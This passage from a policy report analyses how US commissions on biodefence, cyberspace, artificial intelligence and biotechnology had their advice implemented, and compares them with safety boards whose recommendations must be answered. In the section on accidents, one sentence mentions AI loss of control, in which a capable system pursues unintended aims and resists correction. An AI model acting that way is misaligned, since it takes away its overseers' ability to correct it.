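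Dependence on donors can also create conflicts of interest. A commission that recommends more spending on vaccines and diagnostic tests could enrich their makers, so readers need to know who funds the commission. Nothing here suggests that a donor has shaped a recommendation. Official status wouldn't have removed the risk entirely, because the Graham-Talent commission's charter allowed it to accept gifts as well as public money.

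### The latest assessment

The Atlantic Council (2025) announced on 25 September 2025 that the commission was joining its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. Ridge and Donna Shalala, a former secretary of health and human services, were the commission's co-chairs that month, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025). The commission published a plan on toxins in May 2026. In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made artificial intelligence the sixteenth of its technology priorities, because AI can help people create biological threats and detect them.

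The commission's latest overall assessment is that the United States "still is not prepared for a biological attack" 25 years after the anthrax letters. In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, Mauroni (2026) dismissed a similar newspaper headline saying America "remains vulnerable" as clickbait. He has followed the government's programme for two decades and doesn't think it is particularly deep or sophisticated, but he finds the public debate about it worse.

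He has a point about such verdicts. Graham and Talent's commission reached much the same one in 2010, as did their centre in 2011 and the biodefence commission in 2015 and 2021. They may have been right every time. But Graham and Talent also told Congress in 2010 that public health agencies had made "great strides since 2001", and a verdict of "not prepared" can't show such progress. An official who had spent those years improving the response to an attack would learn more from the separate grades the centre gave in 2011.

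## The Cyberspace Solarium Commission and its yearly count of what was done

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in August 2018 to work out how the United States should defend itself against major cyberattacks. Several members were sitting legislators, and the commission drafted many of the laws it wanted Congress to pass. Every year from 2021 to 2025, the commission or its private successor graded progress on each recommendation. The graders counted 22 percent of the original report's 82 recommendations as implemented in 2021 and 48 percent in 2024. The figure fell to 35 percent in 2025, after the Trump administration had cut or closed some of the offices doing the work.

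### Legislators on the commission

Congress created the commission in section 1652 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019. Section 1051 of the same law, *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, created a commission on AI. The cyberspace commission is named after Project Solarium, a task force that President Eisenhower assembled in the early 1950s. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-458*, Congress asked the commission to compare several strategies, including deterring attackers, countering them continuously rather than waiting for an attack, and getting states to comply with international norms. The law provided $4 million for the commission, the law firm Wiley reported in *Important Cyber Provisions Now Law Under the 2019 NDAA*.

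The 14 members came from Congress, the executive branch and the private sector. The co-chairs were Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Wisconsin. Representative Jim Langevin, a Democrat from Rhode Island, was also a member. The executive director, Mark Montgomery, was a retired rear admiral who had been policy director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the yearly defence law. The EMP Commission's members, by contrast, were private citizens, and the 9/11 Commission's charter excluded anyone serving in government, so the members of both had to persuade Congress from outside.

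The commission started slowly. Senator Ben Sasse's outline of the proposal, reposted by the radio station KNLV, set a deadline of 1 September 2019. King's office did not announce the co-chairs until May 2019, less than four months before that date, according to *New Commission Established to Recommend on National Cyber Policy, Strategy* (Martin, 2019). By June, a draft of the next defence law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2500* (2019), contained a section extending the commission. The report came out on 11 March 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, 2020). The EMP Commission had also lost most of its time before its first meeting, but its deadline did not change.

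The Cyberspace Solarium Commission still had political disagreements, even though its members included legislators and officials. "We didn't even agree on everything," the co-chairs wrote in the *CSC Executive Summary* (posted 2022). The commission could offer only a statement of shared principles on whether police should have lawful access to encrypted devices.

### Draft laws as well as advice

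The report proposed a strategy called layered cyber deterrence, which meant shaping how other states behave, denying attackers any benefit and punishing them. Its 82 recommendations fell into six groups, from reorganising the government to using military force.

The commission also prepared *CSC Legislative Proposals* (posted 2022), a document of more than 250 pages. Each proposal has a sentence or two describing what Congress should do, followed by the legal text. The proposal for new cybersecurity committees, for instance, includes a complete Senate resolution establishing a select committee. Congressional staff could copy the text into a bill and then debate the details. After the Hart-Rudman Commission reported, Representative Thornberry had needed seven weeks to turn one of its proposals into a bill.

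Much of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's text went into the defence law for 2021, which Congress was already drafting and was almost certain to pass. The commission published a list matching sections of that law to its recommendations. Section 1716, for example, let CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, issue subpoenas to find out who owns a vulnerable system. Section 1745 ordered a review of whether CISA could carry out its missions and the commission's recommendations.

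Because Congress passes a defence law every year, a proposal that missed one could go into the next. The 2022 law expanded cyber exercises and required the Defense Department to search its own networks for intruders. The 2023 law gave the State Department's cyber bureau a basis in law.

The draft text and the presence of legislators on the commission probably both helped, and their effects are hard to separate. Draft text was clearly not enough on its own, since Congress did not create the select committees. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) found that Congress still had "no appetite" for doing so. The 9/11 Commission's advice on committees had failed for the same reason.

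### The National Cyber Director

The commission's best-known success was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the government's cyber defences. Several agencies shared that responsibility in 2020. The commission proposed a National Cyber Director in the Executive Office of the President, subject to Senate confirmation, and wrote a separate paper on the post. The 2021 defence law created the office.

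The Senate has confirmed three national cyber directors, most recently Sean Cairncross in August 2025, whereas the Bush administration ignored a similar White House post for weapons of mass destruction. The *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) reports that the director's office had completed 33 of the first 36 tasks for carrying out the national cybersecurity strategy by September 2024. Congress gave the office $22 million for 2024, compared with $2.8 billion for CISA. The office had a staff of 85 in 2025.

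The director has limited power. The office can review agencies' cyber budgets before they go to Congress, but it can't move money between departments and has no mandate to settle conflicts between agencies' regulations. The second director, Harry Coker, said when he left in January 2025 that the office relied more on informal authority than on legal powers. Nextgov's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in ‘unprecedented setback’* (2025) also mentions past tensions with the cyber staff of the National Security Council, which is also part of the White House.

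The graders made strengthening the office their first priority in 2025. They wanted President Trump to issue an executive order giving it formal authority to convene civilian agencies and review their cyber budgets, and a mandate to lead efforts to harmonise regulations. An executive order would be quicker than another law but easier to undo. The office is still a considerable gain over what the EMP Commission left, because someone is now responsible for receiving advice about cyber defence across the government, although that person often has to persuade others to act on it.

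### From official commission to private project

The last proposal in the commission's draft laws, numbered 0.0, would have extended the commission's life so that it could track what happened to the other proposals. In the 2021 defence law, Congress required the commission to review implementation and provide annual updates. Covington's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0 Releases Its 2024 Annual Implementation Report* (2024) notes that the first review came out in 2021, the year the commission's mandate expired.

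The work continued under the name CSC 2.0 at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. CPO Magazine's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission* describes it as a nonprofit funded mainly by a think tank, with a smaller staff than the official commission. King and Gallagher stayed on as co-chairs, and Montgomery remained executive director. By October 2025 Gallagher and Langevin had left Congress, and the annual report listed King as "advisory".

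The foundation still presents its private reports as a response to the 2021 mandate, but Congress gave that duty to the official commission, so the foundation could stop publishing them at any time. Like the 9/11 commissioners' private project, it cannot require agencies to provide information, but it has tracked the same list of recommendations over several years.

### How the graders score a recommendation

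Jiwon Ma, a senior policy analyst at the foundation, wrote the full 2025 report, and Montgomery co-wrote the 2024 edition. Both reports place each recommendation in one of five categories.

- **Implemented:** Congress has passed a law that includes the recommendation, the president has issued an order, or someone has taken "other definitive action".
- **Nearing implementation:** a law or order has a clear path to approval, or the recommendation is partly in effect.
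- **On track:** officials or legislators are considering it, or there are other signs of progress.
- **Progress limited:** nobody has rejected it, but nobody is known to be working on it.
- **Significant barriers:** the graders expect no movement soon, but the proposal is "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action".

A recommendation can therefore count as implemented on the day a law passes, before anyone has done what the law requires. In the summer of 2001, the Hart-Rudman Commission's plan for a homeland security agency would have fallen into the lowest category. No category covers proposals that a government has considered and rejected.

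The 2025 report gives the results for all five years as percentages of the original 82 recommendations. The results below are converted to whole numbers.

| Status | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 18 | 25 | 33 | 39 | 29 |
| Nearing implementation | 11 | 23 | 23 | 26 | 28 |
| On track | 36 | 22 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Progress limited | 13 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
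| Significant barriers | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Some press reports use a total of 116 recommendations, which includes 34 added in the commission's later papers. Edwards (2023), in *CSC 2.0 Report*, gave the 2023 implementation rate as 36.2 percent of all 116. The number of original recommendations implemented had fallen from 33 to 29, but comparing Edwards's figure with the 35 percent reported in 2025 hides this decline because the 2025 figure covers only the original 82. On the longer list, the share in 2025 was also 36.2 percent, or 42 recommendations, so the net progress made since 2023 had been lost.

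The longer list is a worse measure because it counts some proposals twice. The National Cyber Director appears both as an original recommendation and as one from a later paper. So does a strategy for the information technology industry, which Ma describes as partly implemented in one entry and fully implemented in the other. The later paper may have asked for something slightly different, but the two entries have the same title. The report also says that more than three-quarters of the 116 are implemented or nearly so, although its chart shows 79, or 68 percent.

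### Ten fewer completed recommendations

The number of completed recommendations fell from 39 to 29 between the 2024 and 2025 reports. The 2025 report calls this "nearly a quarter", but ten out of 39 is slightly more than a quarter. At least ten recommendations must have lost their completed status, and more did if others gained it during the year. The 13 percent regression reported by Nextgov is a fall of 13 percentage points, from 48 to 35 percent. CyberScoop's *US 'slipping' on cybersecurity, annual Cyberspace Solarium Commission report concludes* says that the percentages dropped in every category, but only the top category's percentage did.

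The fall looks smaller if partial progress counts. If each recommendation is scored from 0 (significant barriers) to 4 (implemented), the average fell from 3.17 in 2024 to 2.89 in 2025, slightly below the 2.98 of 2023. Treating the steps as equal is arbitrary, but the number of completed recommendations gives a similar result, since the 2025 total of 29 lies between those for 2022 and 2023.

The State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy is the clearest case of a completed recommendation being undone. It opened in April 2022, and Congress put it into law that December. Its first head, Nathaniel Fick, left on the day of Trump's second inauguration, and the administration had not nominated a replacement by the time of the 2025 report. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio proposed a reorganisation that would lower the bureau's rank. The restructuring spread its experts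 across the department, and the bureau lost staff, money and much of its capacity, even though Congress had not repealed the law. Ma downgraded the recommendation from full to partial implementation.

The administration also closed the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which combined intelligence on cyber threats from across the government and had been re-established by the Biden administration. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the closure in August 2025 as part of a plan to cut her office's staff by 40 percent. The closure also ended monthly classified briefings for companies that run critical infrastructure. The commission had asked Congress to establish the centre in law, but Ma's account mentions only the Biden administration re-establishing it.

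Recommendations carried out by executive order are the least secure, because a later order can undo them. In May 2021 President Biden signed an order that, according to Ma, implemented a recommendation to use federal purchasing rules to improve security. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to rewrite those rules to favour cheaper commercial technology and remove provisions that no statute required, including some on cybersecurity. Ma concedes that the rewrite could speed up government services. The rewrite was still under way, and the text of the entry doesn't give a new score.

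Cuts at CISA affected many recommendations. About a third of its staff had left by October 2025. The joint planning centre at CISA, one of the commission's completed recommendations, has more than 300 participating organisations, but staff losses have stalled plans to add hundreds more. The administration also abolished a council that gave companies legal protection when they discussed threats with the government. In January 2025 it suspended the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major breaches.

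### What the score measures

One of the graders helped run the commission whose influence they are assessing. A high score makes the commission look successful, while a low one supports the project's requests to restore money and staff. This doesn't mean the grades are dishonest. The 2025 report gives its reasons in a paragraph on each recommendation, so readers can check the evidence.

The score is weaker evidence of the commission's influence. Ma and Montgomery wrote in 2024 that most completed recommendations had followed the commission's approach, but that Congress or the administration had achieved others in ways "not initially considered by the Commission". It is reasonable to count those others as progress towards the commission's aims, but less reasonable to credit them to its influence.

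Other people also tend to describe the headline figure more broadly when they repeat it. In 2024, the report counted 65 of the 82 recommendations (79 percent) as implemented or nearly so, and called this "about 80 percent". Wiley's *After the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's Successful Run, What's Left to Do?* (2024) then described it as the share that had become law, had been carried out by the government or was "on track". That larger group was 91 percent in the report's own categories.

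Every recommendation has the same weight in the yearly count. A national law on data security and privacy, which would affect most American companies and which Congress has never passed, counts for as much as creating professorships in cybersecurity for the armed forces. Setting up the office of the National Cyber Director counts for as much as requiring an assessment of the threat from quantum computing. A government could therefore improve its score by starting with studies and pilot programmes. Nothing suggests that anyone planned this, but governments tend to carry out the easy recommendations first, so the early gains probably overstate how much of the difficult work was done.

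The most serious problem is that passing a law doesn't necessarily reduce risk. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents, and Ma counts that recommendation as fully implemented. Three years later, CISA was still writing the regulations. Congress also ordered a plan for restoring the economy after a catastrophic cyberattack. The Biden administration delivered its report late, in August 2023, and dismissed the need for more planning. (Congress had at least required an update every three years, so a later administration will have to look at the question again.)

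The subpoena power has had more visible results. CISA has used it to contact more than 3,000 organisations and help them take vulnerable industrial control devices off the internet, though nobody knows how many attacks this prevented.

Reports of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, rose 74 percent in 2023, while the number of completed recommendations rose by eight. This doesn't show that the recommendations failed, because attackers may have become more active for other reasons and there might have been even more attacks without the new measures. The commission proposed a Bureau of Cyber Statistics to collect better data, but Congress has not created it. The graders can therefore count laws and offices but have little reliable evidence on whether the country is safer.

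### The administration's view and the missing 2026 count

The White House did not immediately comment on the 2025 report, which came out during a government shutdown, but its position on some of the recommendations was already clear. The administration regards much of the earlier work against disinformation as censorship of Americans, and it ended that work deliberately. It also wanted a smaller federal workforce and opposed the diversity programmes that one of the commission's later papers had recommended. The score counts all these decisions as lost progress towards a plan written in 2020. A supporter of the administration could reasonably call some of them policy changes that voters had chosen. That argument is weaker for intelligence briefings to power companies or a vacant post at the State Department, because the administration says it also wants strong cyber defences.

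The former commissioners differed in tone. King said the country was "unilaterally disarming". Langevin was deeply concerned about the cuts but willing to give the administration the benefit of the doubt, and Gallagher was optimistic about what the new cyber officials could do.

No 2026 assessment appears to have come out by early October, although the previous three were published in September or October. The next one will have some progress to record. In March 2026 the National Cyber Director's office published a new seven-page national strategy, with five pages of text, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Officials Praise Trump’s Cyber Strategy, but Some Want More Details* (2026). Industry officials welcomed it, though some wanted more detail. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Is a Strong Playbook* also praised its goals but objected that it didn't name Russia or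 China as adversaries. The article also said CISA had lost nearly 40 percent of its staff.

*CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (Executive Gov, 2026) reports that CISA has since issued its own strategy, under an acting director who took over in February. The agency is to start reviewing its core services within 60 days and present a plan for carrying out the strategy by day 180. The commission's first recommendation was to issue an updated national cyber strategy, so the March document should count in the administration's favour. Under the scoring rules, that recommendation would carry as much weight as the one to strengthen CISA.

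## The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The defence law that created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in August 2018 also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Both commissions drafted legal text and got some of it into the yearly defence bill before they closed. But the AI commission's subject changed much faster. Its mandate ended on 1 October 2021, about fourteen months before the release of ChatGPT.

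### The charter and the members

Representative Elise Stefanik of New York was the main legislator behind the charter, according to the American Institute of Physics. Congress directed the commission to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for national security, as quoted in the Federal Register (2020). Congress was therefore mainly asking how the country could build and use more AI. Ethics was one of nine subjects it listed.

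The secretary of defense chose two of the commission's 15 members, and the secretary of commerce chose one. The senior members of both parties on six congressional committees chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. The others included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, the director of Microsoft's research laboratories and the head of AI at Google Cloud. Unlike the Solarium commission, this commission had no sitting legislators.

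Congress gave the commission $10 million from the Defense Department's appropriation but made it independent of the department. The first report was due by 9 February 2019, 180 days after enactment, but the members did not hold their first full meeting until 11 March. That report and the next were both late. In December 2019 Congress moved the commission's closing date from October 2020 to October 2021 and set March 2021 as the deadline for the final report.

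The commission met that deadline, approving the report at a public meeting on 1 March, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). It then had seven months to promote the report, slightly more than the Hart-Rudman Commission had. The main finding, in NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, was that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". NSCAI's *The Final Report* has 16 chapters of conclusions, plus "Blueprints for Action" with more detailed steps for the government. The members wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They also wanted $40 billion for AI research and development, which they called a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

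### Recommendations in time for the defence bill

The commission decided to publish recommendations every quarter, as its members became confident in them, rather than wait for its final report. It gave the 2020 timetables for the defence and budget laws as one reason. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published that March, covered research spending, military uses, the workforce, hardware, cooperation with allies and ethics. One appendix listed the money needed and another contained draft legislation.

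Stefanik then offered a package of the commission's recommendations as an amendment to the defence bill. A U.S. House of Representatives (2020) log lists it for the committee session of 1 July. Four commissioners also testified at a House hearing that year, where the chairman said that "this committee" had created the commission. They were advising legislators who had asked for the advice and were about to write the bill. Agencies had lent staff to the commission, according to NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*, so some of the officials who would have to carry out its proposals already knew about them.

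The resulting defence act for 2021 contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up a civilian programme to coordinate federal AI research. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, called its 63 pages the closest thing to a national AI strategy that Congress had formally endorsed. The commission was only partly responsible for the initiative act, which had its own sponsors in the science committees and took long negotiation. The commission's effect is easier to see in the military sections of the law, which raised the rank of the Pentagon's AI centre by making its director report to the deputy secretary of defense.

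### The lawsuit over records and meetings

The commission met in private for more than a year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, asked the Defense Department for the commission's papers in February 2019 and asked the commission in September. It received none and sued on 27 September. By then, according to its complaint, the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings.

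Judge Trevor McFadden first refused to order an immediate release, because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause it irreparable harm. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), issued on 3 December, he then held that the Freedom of Information Act covered the commission. The act applies to any "establishment in the executive branch", and the commission's charter described it in almost exactly those words. Congress had also written no exemption for the AI commission, although it had expressly exempted the Solarium commission in another section of the law that created both.

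The government replied that a body with no power except to advise should not count as an agency. McFadden answered that the precedents the government cited concerned offices in the White House. The White House (2018) had already complained in a signing statement that the law "purports to establish" an advisory commission "in the executive branch". The executive branch was an odd place for a commission whose members were mostly chosen by legislators, but McFadden decided the case on the wording of the charter.

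The government next argued that an agency under the Freedom of Information Act could not also be an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings. McFadden rejected this argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, decided in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on 1 June 2020, reasoning that a body can both release past records on request and hold open meetings. The Federal Advisory Committee Act also adopts the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for sensitive material.

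The government also relied on an exception for committees made up entirely of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees. The charter made the commissioners federal employees, but McFadden found that they were temporary, since they served only for the life of a temporary commission, and intermittent, since all of them had other jobs and the full commission met every other month. If such employees qualified for the exception, an agency could avoid the law by putting a few private citizens on its payroll. EPIC lost its claims under a third law, on administrative procedure, because the commission had no power to make binding decisions, but the judge could still order the commission to open its meetings.

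The commission held its first live-streamed meeting seven weeks later, on 20 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). It released records in 14 batches between January 2020 and February 2021, by EPIC's count. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that the parties settled in July 2021.

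EPIC called the case a great success, and it did win public access. Anyone can now read working-group papers that would otherwise have stayed closed for years, as many of the 9/11 Commission's papers have. But the rulings came late for members of the public who wanted to influence the first recommendations. The House committee had Stefanik's package on 1 July, 19 days before the public could watch a meeting. EPIC had also asked the commission to propose binding limits on AI for Congress to enact, but EPIC said the final report proposed none.

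### Three recommendations after 2021

The commission wanted the United States to state publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Defense Department's 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions, and Congress put a similar principle into the defence law for 2025. The commission had also asked for matching commitments from Russia and China. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision, but Russia didn't join them. The recommendation was easy to accept because it restated existing US policy and cost nothing, and NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* concedes that nobody could verify such promises.

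The national AI research resource was meant to give academic researchers the computing power and data that only large companies could afford. In the 2021 defence law, Congress ordered a task force to plan it. In January 2023 the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot a year later, relying heavily on computing time and services donated by companies and other agencies. The resource was still a pilot at the start of 2026 because a bill to make it permanent had not passed. The Trump administration had endorsed the idea in its AI plan of July 2025, which suggests the obstacle was funding rather than opposition to the idea.

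Neither Biden nor Trump had created the proposed White House technology council by the start of 2026. The council, chaired by the vice president, would have settled questions that cut across security, economic and science policy. The White House already had a council for national security, another for economic policy and an office for science, and each would have lost some influence to the new council. The Hart-Rudman Commission's plan had met the same obstacle.

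### Accidents, escalation and loss of control

The final report did discuss accidents. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the summary of its seventh chapter, says that AI systems are vulnerable to attack and often brittle near the limits of their competence, that those limits are hard to predict, and that people may trust the systems too much or too little. The commission wanted more research on security and interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its results). It also wanted continuous testing, monitoring of systems while they run, and designs that would limit the damage when a component failed. It said Congress and the public needed to see that the government could fix critical flaws "in time to prevent inadvertent disasters".

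Much of this concern was practical. The chapter opens with a warning that if systems often fail, commanders won't adopt them and Congress won't fund them. An accident was therefore partly a threat to the adoption of AI, which the commission was chartered to promote.

The most serious accident discussed in the fourth chapter is an unintended war. The commission thought that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could make a crisis unstable or escalate a conflict. It recommended talks with Russia and China, international standards for testing, and research on how to verify future arms control agreements. It opposed a global ban, arguing that properly tested weapons used under human authority could comply with the laws of war, and that US competitors showed little sign of equally careful procedures. It also considered a ban unverifiable with the technology of the time, so its position was at least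 consistent. EPIC criticised its opposition to a ban.

Neither summary covers loss of control in the sense that later became common, where a capable system pursues aims its developers did not intend and resists correction. The commission's remedies assume that systems fail because they are inaccurate, attacked or badly used. Another chapter warned that AI could help an enemy design a pathogen. The Future of Life Institute (2020) and two other groups had urged the commission to go further on biological threats and to consider in its final report how AI could help against infectious disease.

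By September 2025, people in Washington were discussing a wider set of dangers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum at the US Capitol on warning signs of more autonomous systems and what the government could do early about misuse, proliferation and possible loss of control. Policymakers attended, but private groups organised it.

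### Which findings aged, and who could revise them

The commission based its advice on the AI systems of 2020. The examples in the seventh chapter are systems for perception and classification, whose failures can be counted as false positives and false negatives. A tester can measure how often these errors occur using a set of labelled images. There is no comparable error rate for a language model that writes software or carries out a long task on its own, because nobody has a complete list of the right answers. A footnote suggests labelling each system with the "narrow task/mission" it was designed for, which makes sense for a program that finds tanks in satellite photographs but not for a general-purpose model.

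Other advice from the same chapter has lasted better because it doesn't depend on how a system works inside. The commission wanted agencies to retest a system whenever they used it in a new setting, which matters more when one model has thousands of uses. It also warned that monitoring software must itself be protected, because attackers could get in through it. The advice about Russia became outdated for political reasons. The commission wanted the United States to discuss AI with Russia in an existing security dialogue, which the United States suspended after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

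Nobody had the job of marking what was out of date in the report. The nearest candidate was the advisory committee for the national AI initiative. By statute, the committee advises the president on American competitiveness in AI and on progress in carrying out the initiative, but it does not have to review the commission's findings. The U.S. Congress required a first report by 1 January 2022 and another at least every three years. A committee that did only the legal minimum could have reported just before that date and not covered ChatGPT until the end of 2024.

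The commission provided for revision in one place. It asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to provide and "regularly refresh" standards and tools for judging AI systems. The agency published a framework for managing AI risk in January 2023, as the 2021 defence law required. Because it is a standing agency, it could add a supplement on generative AI in July 2024, whereas the commission had no way to correct its report after its mandate ended in October 2021. An archived copy of the commission's website, NSCAI's *The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dates from four days after the mandate ended.

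A private commission has since covered part of the same subject. Its report, the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), lists people from NVIDIA, AMD, Cisco and Anthropic. Like its official predecessor, it is mainly about American leadership and draws on people from companies with a direct interest in its conclusions.

### The Special Competitive Studies Project

Within weeks of the commission's closure, its team continued as the Special Competitive Studies Project. Miller (2021) reports in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* that the people who had produced the 756-page report would carry on with Schmidt's backing and his own money. Yll Bajraktari, whom NSCAI's *Staff List* names as the commission's executive director, led the new project.

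Unlike the Solarium commission's successor, the project did not keep a yearly count of the AI commission's recommendations. The project says on its website that it "expands the technologies beyond AI and the scope of concern beyond national security". Not keeping a count was reasonable because the subject was moving so quickly that a score against a list written in 2021 would soon have measured the wrong things. But it left outsiders with no simple way to see what the government had done with the original advice.

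The project's funding added to an existing argument about Schmidt. In October 2022 CNBC reported that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. The commission had recommended large increases in federal spending on AI, so critics saw a conflict of interest. His spokesperson replied that he had followed all the rules, and CNBC found no indication that he had broken any. EPIC's lawsuit had already shown that he filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form. Defenders can also note that Congress wanted industry experts, and that many of the people who knew most about AI in 2018 worked for companies that stood to gain from it.

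The reply addresses whether Schmidt acted lawfully. It is less help in judging how far to trust the advice, because a disclosure to ethics officials doesn't tell the public what the chairman owned. His investments did not necessarily shape the report. All 15 members worked on it, and several others came from firms with far larger interests in federal contracts.

The private project was harder to examine than the commission had been, because government ethics rules and the laws on open meetings and records don't cover think tanks. It also depended at first on one wealthy donor, Schmidt, who kept a staff together when public money stopped. Such a donor can also decide what the staff studies.

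### The biotechnology commission

Congress took a different approach to closing the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which it created in the defence law for 2022. Senator Todd Young of Indiana chaired the commission, and its members included other sitting legislators from both parties, as well as Schmidt. The commission published its main report on 8 April 2025 and asked for at least $15 billion over five years. It then planned to stay open through 2026 to help carry out its proposals, whereas the AI commission had only seven months for the same work.

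The extra time covered at least one full cycle of the defence bill. The 2026 defence law, which President Trump signed in December 2025, included several measures on military biotechnology and restricted federal purchases from certain foreign biotechnology companies. The commission had supported that restriction but deserves only part of the credit for it, because legislators had introduced a bill for it in early 2024, more than a year before the commission's report.

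The most important part of the commission's handoff was a proposed National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House. After the commission closed, the office would coordinate federal work on biotechnology and receive the commission's unfinished proposals. Young and other members introduced a bill to create the office, but it had not passed by the end of 2025. If the office is not created, the legislators on the commission can still keep introducing its draft laws as long as they hold their seats.

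## Boards and inquiries whose recommendations must be answered

Two US safety boards can require an answer to their recommendations, which none of the commissions on electromagnetic pulse, terrorism, cyberspace or artificial intelligence could do. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees safety at the sites that make and maintain nuclear weapons. Both are standing bodies. Neither can order anyone to follow its advice, but a cabinet secretary who receives a recommendation from either board must accept or refuse it by a deadline and explain any refusal. The Transportation Department still often resists the NTSB's advice. The Energy Department stopped answering much of the DNFSB's correspondence in 2026, when the board was down to one member.

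### The National Transportation Safety Board

The U.S. Code's *§ 1135* gives the secretary of transportation 90 days to reply in writing to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board. The reply must say whether the secretary intends to adopt all of the recommendation, part of it or none. The secretary must give a timetable for whatever is accepted and detailed reasons for whatever is refused. The board must publish every recommendation and reply, and since 2024 it has had to do so in a free online database. Before then, it could charge a reasonable price for copies. DOT (2026), the Transportation Department's order on these replies, shortens the deadline to 30 days for recommendations that the board calls urgent.

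This section of the statute requires only the secretary to reply to the board's recommendations, although the board also sends them to airlines, railway companies, manufacturers and state governments.

Congress has sometimes required more than a single reply. Every year the secretary must report on airline recommendations that the department has refused or not yet carried out, and must explain any missed deadline. In 2003 Congress also required progress reports on three subjects, including safety at railway crossings. If a report was 30 days late, the board had to notify two congressional committees. Few commission charters cover what happens when an addressee doesn't answer.

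The board then judges the reply. If it is inadequate, the board classifies the recommendation as "open, unacceptable response", according to PHMSA's *Aviation Recommendations*, a page from the federal regulator for pipelines and hazardous materials. Other categories cover acceptable replies, acceptable alternatives, replies received and replies still awaited. The board follows each recommendation until it is closed, usually after several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. To close one as acceptable, the board looks for action by the recipient, which is a stricter test than in the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's private count, where passing a law could be enough.

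NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* gives the latest full-year figures. The board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. The table shows those addressed to the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard.

| Agency | Closed in 2025, acceptable | Closed in 2025, unacceptable | Open at end of 2025, unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
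| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Other transport agencies | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

Recipients of all kinds did what the board wanted in 90 percent of closed cases. That figure overstates their compliance, because a recommendation that an agency resists can stay open for years without counting as a failure. The highway safety agency had no unacceptable closures in 2025, but it had 62 open recommendations to which the board considered its response unacceptable. The 197 open cases built up over many years, so adding them to one year's closures wouldn't give an accurate rate. The 113 acceptable closures were well below the 2021 to 2025 average of 188 a year. The board says the number fluctuates for various reasons.

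Longer-term figures depend just as much on the definition. An old, undated AVweb item, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, reports the board's own estimate that almost 82 percent of its recommendations since 1967 had succeeded. The Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism's *Up in the Air* found that the board had marked nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration since 2000 as closed with unacceptable action or as superseded by a new recommendation after a later crash. The agency did not necessarily refuse the superseded recommendations, but the board had to ask again.

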